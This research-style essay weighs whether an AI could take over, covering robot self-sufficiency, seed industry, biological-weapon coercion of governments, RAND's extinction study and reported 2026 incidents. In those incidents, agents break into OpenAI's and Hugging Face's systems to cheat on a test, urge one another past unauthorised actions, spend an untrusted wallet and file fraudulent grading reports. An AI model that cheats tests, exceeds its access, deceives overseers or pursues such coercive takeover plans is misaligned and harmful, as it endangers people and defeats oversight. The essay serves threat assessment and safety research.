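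Recent progress gives Cotra some support. Binder writes that robots trained on recordings of people operating machines by remote control can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Cotra points to Google DeepMind's videos of robots coping with small changes in their surroundings. But a robot that usually succeeds still needs somebody nearby for when it fails. Lee recalls that ten years ago, software from the driverless taxi company Waymo handled 99 percent of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix.

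He worries about repair as much as dexterity. A human body heals its own cuts and can work for decades, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is useless to a business, however clever it is. Six years ago he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. They worked well and needed no breakthrough. The company that makes them has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and he suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profits are the reasons. Once someone builds a humanoid robot that can do everything a person can, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of cheap, durable ones.

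Machines would also need knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if every worker in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on people who know the quirks of one particular machine. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on these jobs because chip factories can't keep up with demand, and that a capable enough AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The first argument is stronger for chip factories than for their thousands of obscure suppliers, where automation would pay less. For those suppliers, her argument relies on general-purpose robots that can learn whatever job comes up.

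Lee's strongest point against Shulman is that many jobs are scattered around the world. Workers climb telephone poles, fell trees and crawl under floors to connect cables. A robot might do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, but the person who does the rest has to be in Chile. Cotra suggested that an AI civilization with millions of robots might need only thousands of people. Lee thought it would need far more, perhaps tens of millions.

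If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder says, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labor. So a few jobs that only people could do would not prevent an industrial explosion, but they would prevent self-sufficiency, because even an economy 20 times larger would stop if the people doing those jobs died. A government that fears a rival's robot factories has to worry about the growth, but whether AI could kill everyone and survive depends on self-sufficiency.

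### Could AI rebuild from wreckage?

An AI might not need to replace the whole economy before it struck. Shulman told Patel that it could rebuild industry from a seed in some remote place, starting with the tools that make more tools. He imagined something like a much better 3D printer, less efficient than today's specialized suppliers but flexible enough to produce more parts than it lost to wear. He called this "a very extreme technological demand". With current technology the seed would have to be very large, and a compact one would require inventions the AI had yet to make.

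Other people who worry about AI have argued over how few machines an AI would need to start rebuilding the economy without people. Doubters say that a takeover would wreck the trade and maintenance AI depends on, and that power grids would fail within days or weeks, stopping the chips and robots. Someone who takes the danger more seriously replied with a scenario in which everyone is dead and one AI, as able as a great scientist, is left running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. It could collect more chips and panels from abandoned houses and data centers. Solar panels last about 30 years and chips can last for decades, so the AI would have time to learn how to make new ones. It could use slow, simple chip-making equipment that no company would bother with today. One doubter agreed that this AI could rebuild, though painfully slowly, after realizing that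 it didn't need the grid.

The concession depends on fitting that much ability onto one chip. The model Shulman discussed with Patel needed a thousand chips just to hold it, and a model that size would require something like a small solar farm and robots already skilled enough to maintain it. Scavenging makes the seed easier to build than Shulman's version, since people would have left behind the parts that are hardest to make. It also makes the first years very risky for the AI, which could lose everything if both robots broke.

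### What nanotechnology would change

Davidson and Hadshar put nanotechnology last in their industrial explosion, after robot factories, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought treats days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for machines complex enough to rebuild an economy. The fastest-growing bacteria that live on sunlight double in a day. At that rate, 17 doublings would take 17 days, compared with 17 years for robots. Nanotechnology would also need fewer mines, factories and suppliers, which is why Shulman thought it would make a takeover much easier.

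If ordinary robots can eventually do all the work, nanotechnology mainly makes the process faster. But Lee thinks steel and plastic may never match a hand that repairs itself, and that replacing people might take a different kind of technology, which could be decades away. Cotra agrees that such a technology is possible but thinks very capable AI might develop it before robots are good enough, perhaps as tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Self-sufficiency would then depend on something close to the nanotechnology that Shulman wanted to leave out.

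The next few years should provide some evidence. Lee would change his mind if the number of humanoid robots rose rapidly while they became cheap and easy to repair, even if their hands stayed clumsy, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. The number of robots shipped in 2026 counts against his view, but it doesn't measure how long a robot lasts or how much useful work it does. If companies instead automate with specialized machines and keep people for the last few percent of each job, he would expect people to remain essential.

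Cotra would push her forecast back if general-purpose robots stopped improving, or if machines of any kind failed to take over more of the work. She would most like someone to examine the whole AI supply chain, from mines to power plants, and count the people it cannot run without. She guesses that the number today is tens of millions. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI could perhaps recruit that many by threatening or persuading them.

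## Could AI gain power while it still depends on people?

Some people who take the danger of AI seriously conclude that a takeover needs nanotechnology after all, because robot factories are large and satellites can photograph them. Yudkowsky's nanomachines would multiply unseen, but an AI with ordinary machines would have to spend perhaps a year or more building factories, mines and chip plants until they rivaled the present world economy in size. Meanwhile, it would run in a limited number of data centers, which a government could bomb or cut off from electricity.

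Even if the AI secretly ruled one country through human front men, other nuclear powers could see what that country was building. People who make this objection imagine states with their own armies and industries joining forces against a common enemy, like the Allies in the Second World War, rather than bands of rebels fighting robots.

The objection seems right about an AI that has revealed itself, and Shulman accepts much of it. When Patel asked whether long supply chains would hold an AI back, he agreed that its dependence on them would be a weakness if it revealed itself early. He thought the chains would protect people mainly by giving governments a chance to regulate AI before any of this began.

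### Factories that people want

The usual reply is that people could see the factories without suspecting anything. If an AI designs a data center that robots can maintain, companies will gladly buy it and do whatever work the robots can't yet do. The robot-run part of the economy would grow faster than the rest. In time it could outbid everyone else for land, lobbyists and security guards, without any single event that looked like the start of a war. One defender of this view compares the result to the enclosures in early modern England, when landlords fenced off common land and villagers had few ways to resist.

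Some buyers might not know they were dealing with an AI. Patel could imagine an AI posing as a criminal gang that wanted a server farm because no cloud company would rent to it.

Dependence on AI also makes it harder to shut down. A government that closes a data center today mostly hurts the company that owns it. If AI ran the ports, hospitals and power grid, switching it off would hurt everyone. People who can't agree to restrict AI now may find agreement even harder later. Still, governments have accepted enormous losses in wars when they thought their survival was at stake, so the harm from a shutdown would be more likely to delay a response than to prevent one.

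The reply therefore answers only part of the objection. The AI no longer has to hide its factories, but it still has to hide its goals for years while huge numbers of its copies work under inspection. If people discover the plan halfway through, the factories will be unfinished, dependent on human workers and easy to find. The AI would then need a way to hold off governments, which is the purpose of the biological weapon in Shulman's account.

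### When would a biological threat be credible?

Unlike a nuclear state, an AI that still needs people would destroy itself by carrying out a threat to use a biological weapon against them, even if nobody struck back.

The threat can still be credible. A nuclear state would gain nothing by retaliating after its cities were destroyed, but its enemies hesitate to attack because they can't be sure it won't. The AI would also have little to lose if a government were about to bomb the server farms. Shulman adds that training constantly creates and deletes copies of an AI, so its goals after training probably don't include keeping any one copy alive. Such an AI could accept losing most of its copies if a few survived with the means to rebuild.

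Shulman thinks rivalry could make AI factions more careful if they are bad at coordinating. A faction that attacked another would be like a lion that risks its life to remove one competitor among many, while the lions that stay out of the fight benefit.

How credible the AI's threat must be to deter a government depends on what its leaders expect to happen if they give in. Suppose, for illustration, that the weapon would kill half the population, that an attack on the server farms would certainly stop the AI, and that a takeover would have a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. If giving in makes a takeover certain, the expected death toll is 20 percent of the population. The expected death toll from attacking is half the population multiplied by the chance that the AI carries out its threat. A leader who wanted only to minimize expected deaths would attack unless that chance was above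 40 percent. If the leader thought that giving in would lead to a takeover only half the time, the threshold would fall to 20 percent, so the threat is most likely to deter leaders who don't expect a takeover.

An AI would probably struggle to spare its workforce by threatening only one country, because infectious diseases cross borders and the countries best able to destroy server farms tend to be the ones that host them or make their parts. A weapon that didn't spread from person to person might stay within one country, but it would need large delivery systems, and Shulman chose biological weapons because they require so little equipment.

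Shulman also described a case in which the AI releases a disease that will kill people "soon but not yet" and cures only those who surrender, while everyone can see what happens to the rest. Those who surrender would do the work the AI still needs from people, such as keeping the power on. The threat would also set governments against one another, because each would be tempted to surrender first.

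The plan has practical weaknesses that Shulman didn't discuss. To treat hundreds of millions of people, the AI would need factories, trucks and medical staff, nearly all of them under human control. A government that surrendered could pass doses to its allies, and scientists with a sample could try to copy it. Panic and illness might shut down power stations before the treatment arrived. People could change their minds once they were cured. Governments that shared medicine and information would also be much harder to coerce than a frightened government acting alone, which might well give in.

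An AI with Shulman's seed of machinery could carry out its threat and survive, but it would also have less need to threaten anyone. The threat is least credible early on, when the AI needs it most. The threat might still gain the AI time, but governments could test in small steps whether it was bluffing, for example by cutting power to one data center and then another. No single step would give the AI much reason to destroy the people it depends on.

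### RAND's study of extinction

The RAND Corporation, a research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined the more extreme outcome of human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to human survival. They tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or global warming to kill everyone. They considered whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a collapse that left survivors.

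The team concluded that even if an AI fired all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads held by nine countries, some people would probably survive. Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. The team thought a combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. The team concluded in its report that "we cannot rule out the possibility", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

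The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone wouldn't make the Earth uninhabitable, but much stronger greenhouse gases could if someone made enough of them. The authors found it unclear what an AI would contribute to such a plan.

In all three scenarios, the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people while staying hidden, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. The report supports the doubts about a biological threat on the last point, arguing that the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

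Shulman's question is about takeover rather than extinction, and a takeover can leave nearly everyone alive. An AI would need to control physical systems and be able to deceive people, but it could take power without wanting extinction and while humans still maintained it. Rulers seldom gain power by killing all their subjects. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers hit Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the population. After winning, an AI could take as long as it liked to do anything else it wanted, including killing the survivors.

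The Dutch comparison also has a weakness, because a German army was already in the country when the bombs fell, and an AI without robots would have no such army. RAND's findings do little to change Shulman's estimate of takeover, but they are a good reason to estimate the probabilities of takeover and extinction separately.

### The hacking incidents of 2026

Hacking is the most important of the methods Shulman describes, because the others depend on it. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into real systems that nobody had asked them to enter.

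The most serious case began in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several unreleased or lightly safeguarded models could find software flaws. The company meant to keep the agents off the internet and mostly away from one another, but they got around both restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was agents trying to cheat by finding the test's answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

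The agents' cooperation bears most directly on Shulman's argument. While working on separate tasks, they set up an improvised message board, divided the labor and sometimes described themselves as a "swarm". Some stopped working on their own tasks to look for things useful to the group. When one agent hesitated over an action it recognized as unauthorized, another posted a message telling it to go ahead. When Patel asked how AIs could coordinate, Shulman suggested that they might leave messages for one another in public web pages. Fortune (2026) reported a very similar case, in which OpenAI agents turned a wiki site into a place to share tips on cheating in tests.

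But the agents conspired poorly. They got in each other's way, and some kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer they needed, because they wrongly believed the test required more. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test runs. It later locked away the model chiefly responsible. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents sought power for any purpose beyond the test, but they showed that AIs can gain access and allies, and act in secret, in pursuit of a very small goal.

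The Australian case occurred on June 19. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government body, so it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

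According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but the company didn't write to the agency until September 10. Its email went to a public address for security tips, where staff noticed it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach a week after that. In Shulman's scenario, misbehavior goes unnoticed because AIs have corrupted the reports, but here slow reviews and an unwatched inbox were enough to keep Australian officials from learning of the breach for nearly three months.

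By September 26, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organizations about misaligned agent activity (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). By mid-October, it had published 19 cases (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). In the latest case, an AI that OpenAI used to grade other AIs tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. This is a small example of the danger Shulman saw in using AIs to police AIs.

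METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives a more reassuring picture of what agents could do before the July break-in. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 21 of them from Anthropic's published accounts of its own models. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. But no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in its logs, so ordinary monitoring could have caught every case if somebody had applied it. METR judged that surviving a determined effort to shut them down was well beyond the agents' observed abilities. The 2026 International AI Safety Report likewise concluded that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, AI systems would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting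 shutdown.

Together, the incidents support Shulman's claims about how easily AIs can break into computers and cooperate, but they give much less support to the idea that AIs could hide for years. His case would be much stronger if agents tampered with the tools people use to inspect them and kept it hidden through a serious search. A fall in reported incidents would be harder to interpret, because agents might be behaving better or just hiding their misbehavior better. A more useful test would be to plant agents made to misbehave and see how many the monitors catch. If the monitors caught nearly all of them, even as the agents became more capable, the early part of Shulman's story would look less likely.

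### Laboratory work and hired help

Evidence about biology is harder to connect to a takeover. A controlled trial can give some novices an AI assistant and others only ordinary reference material, then compare how well they do on harmless laboratory work. If the novices with AI did much better, it would mean that AI can supply skills people usually learn from years of practice. That matters greatly for terrorism, but Shulman's scenario also requires the AI to choose the project itself and complete it without anyone realizing what it is for.

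RAND thought an AI would need either human assistants or generally capable robots for this work. Robots would remove the need for accomplices, so an AI that carried out long laboratory projects without staff would support Shulman's argument more than one that scored well on a biology exam. If novices with excellent AI advice kept failing at lab work, that would be evidence against the idea that intelligence can make up for a lack of equipment and experience.

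Whether people would help an AI is a separate question, and measuring persuasion may not answer it. In a typical experiment, volunteers discuss a political issue with an AI and then report whether their opinions have changed. Patel's example of a successful manipulator was Lyndon Johnson, who spent decades convincing conservative Southern politicians that he was their ally and then, as president, did the opposite of what they expected. Johnson misled them about his own views on civil rights without needing to change theirs. An AI that hired people under false pretenses would be doing something similar, and a study of changed opinions wouldn't measure how well it could do this.

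An AI could get some kinds of help without persuading anyone. A police officer who looks up a name and finds an arrest warrant will usually make the arrest without asking who entered it. An AI that controlled the database could have someone arrested without ever speaking to the officer. The AI in Shulman's argument could therefore use hacking to get human help, as long as the hacking stayed secret, but it would lose that help once people stopped trusting their screens.

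Among the cases OpenAI has disclosed, the closest to an AI paying for help is a purchase on June 26. According to Forlini, a model being tested found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and spent money from it to complete a task. The model questioned whether it had permission, then decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September. The case shows that an agent will sometimes spend other people's money, but not that it could recruit a stranger, give him instructions and keep him quiet.

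A company could safely test the rest of Shulman's argument by giving an agent a budget and a harmless construction project, to see whether it could hire and manage people who didn't know their employer was an AI. Success over several months would strengthen his case considerably. If the workers often grew suspicious, asked to meet someone in person or went to the police, an AI that still depended on people would find it much harder to keep its plans secret.
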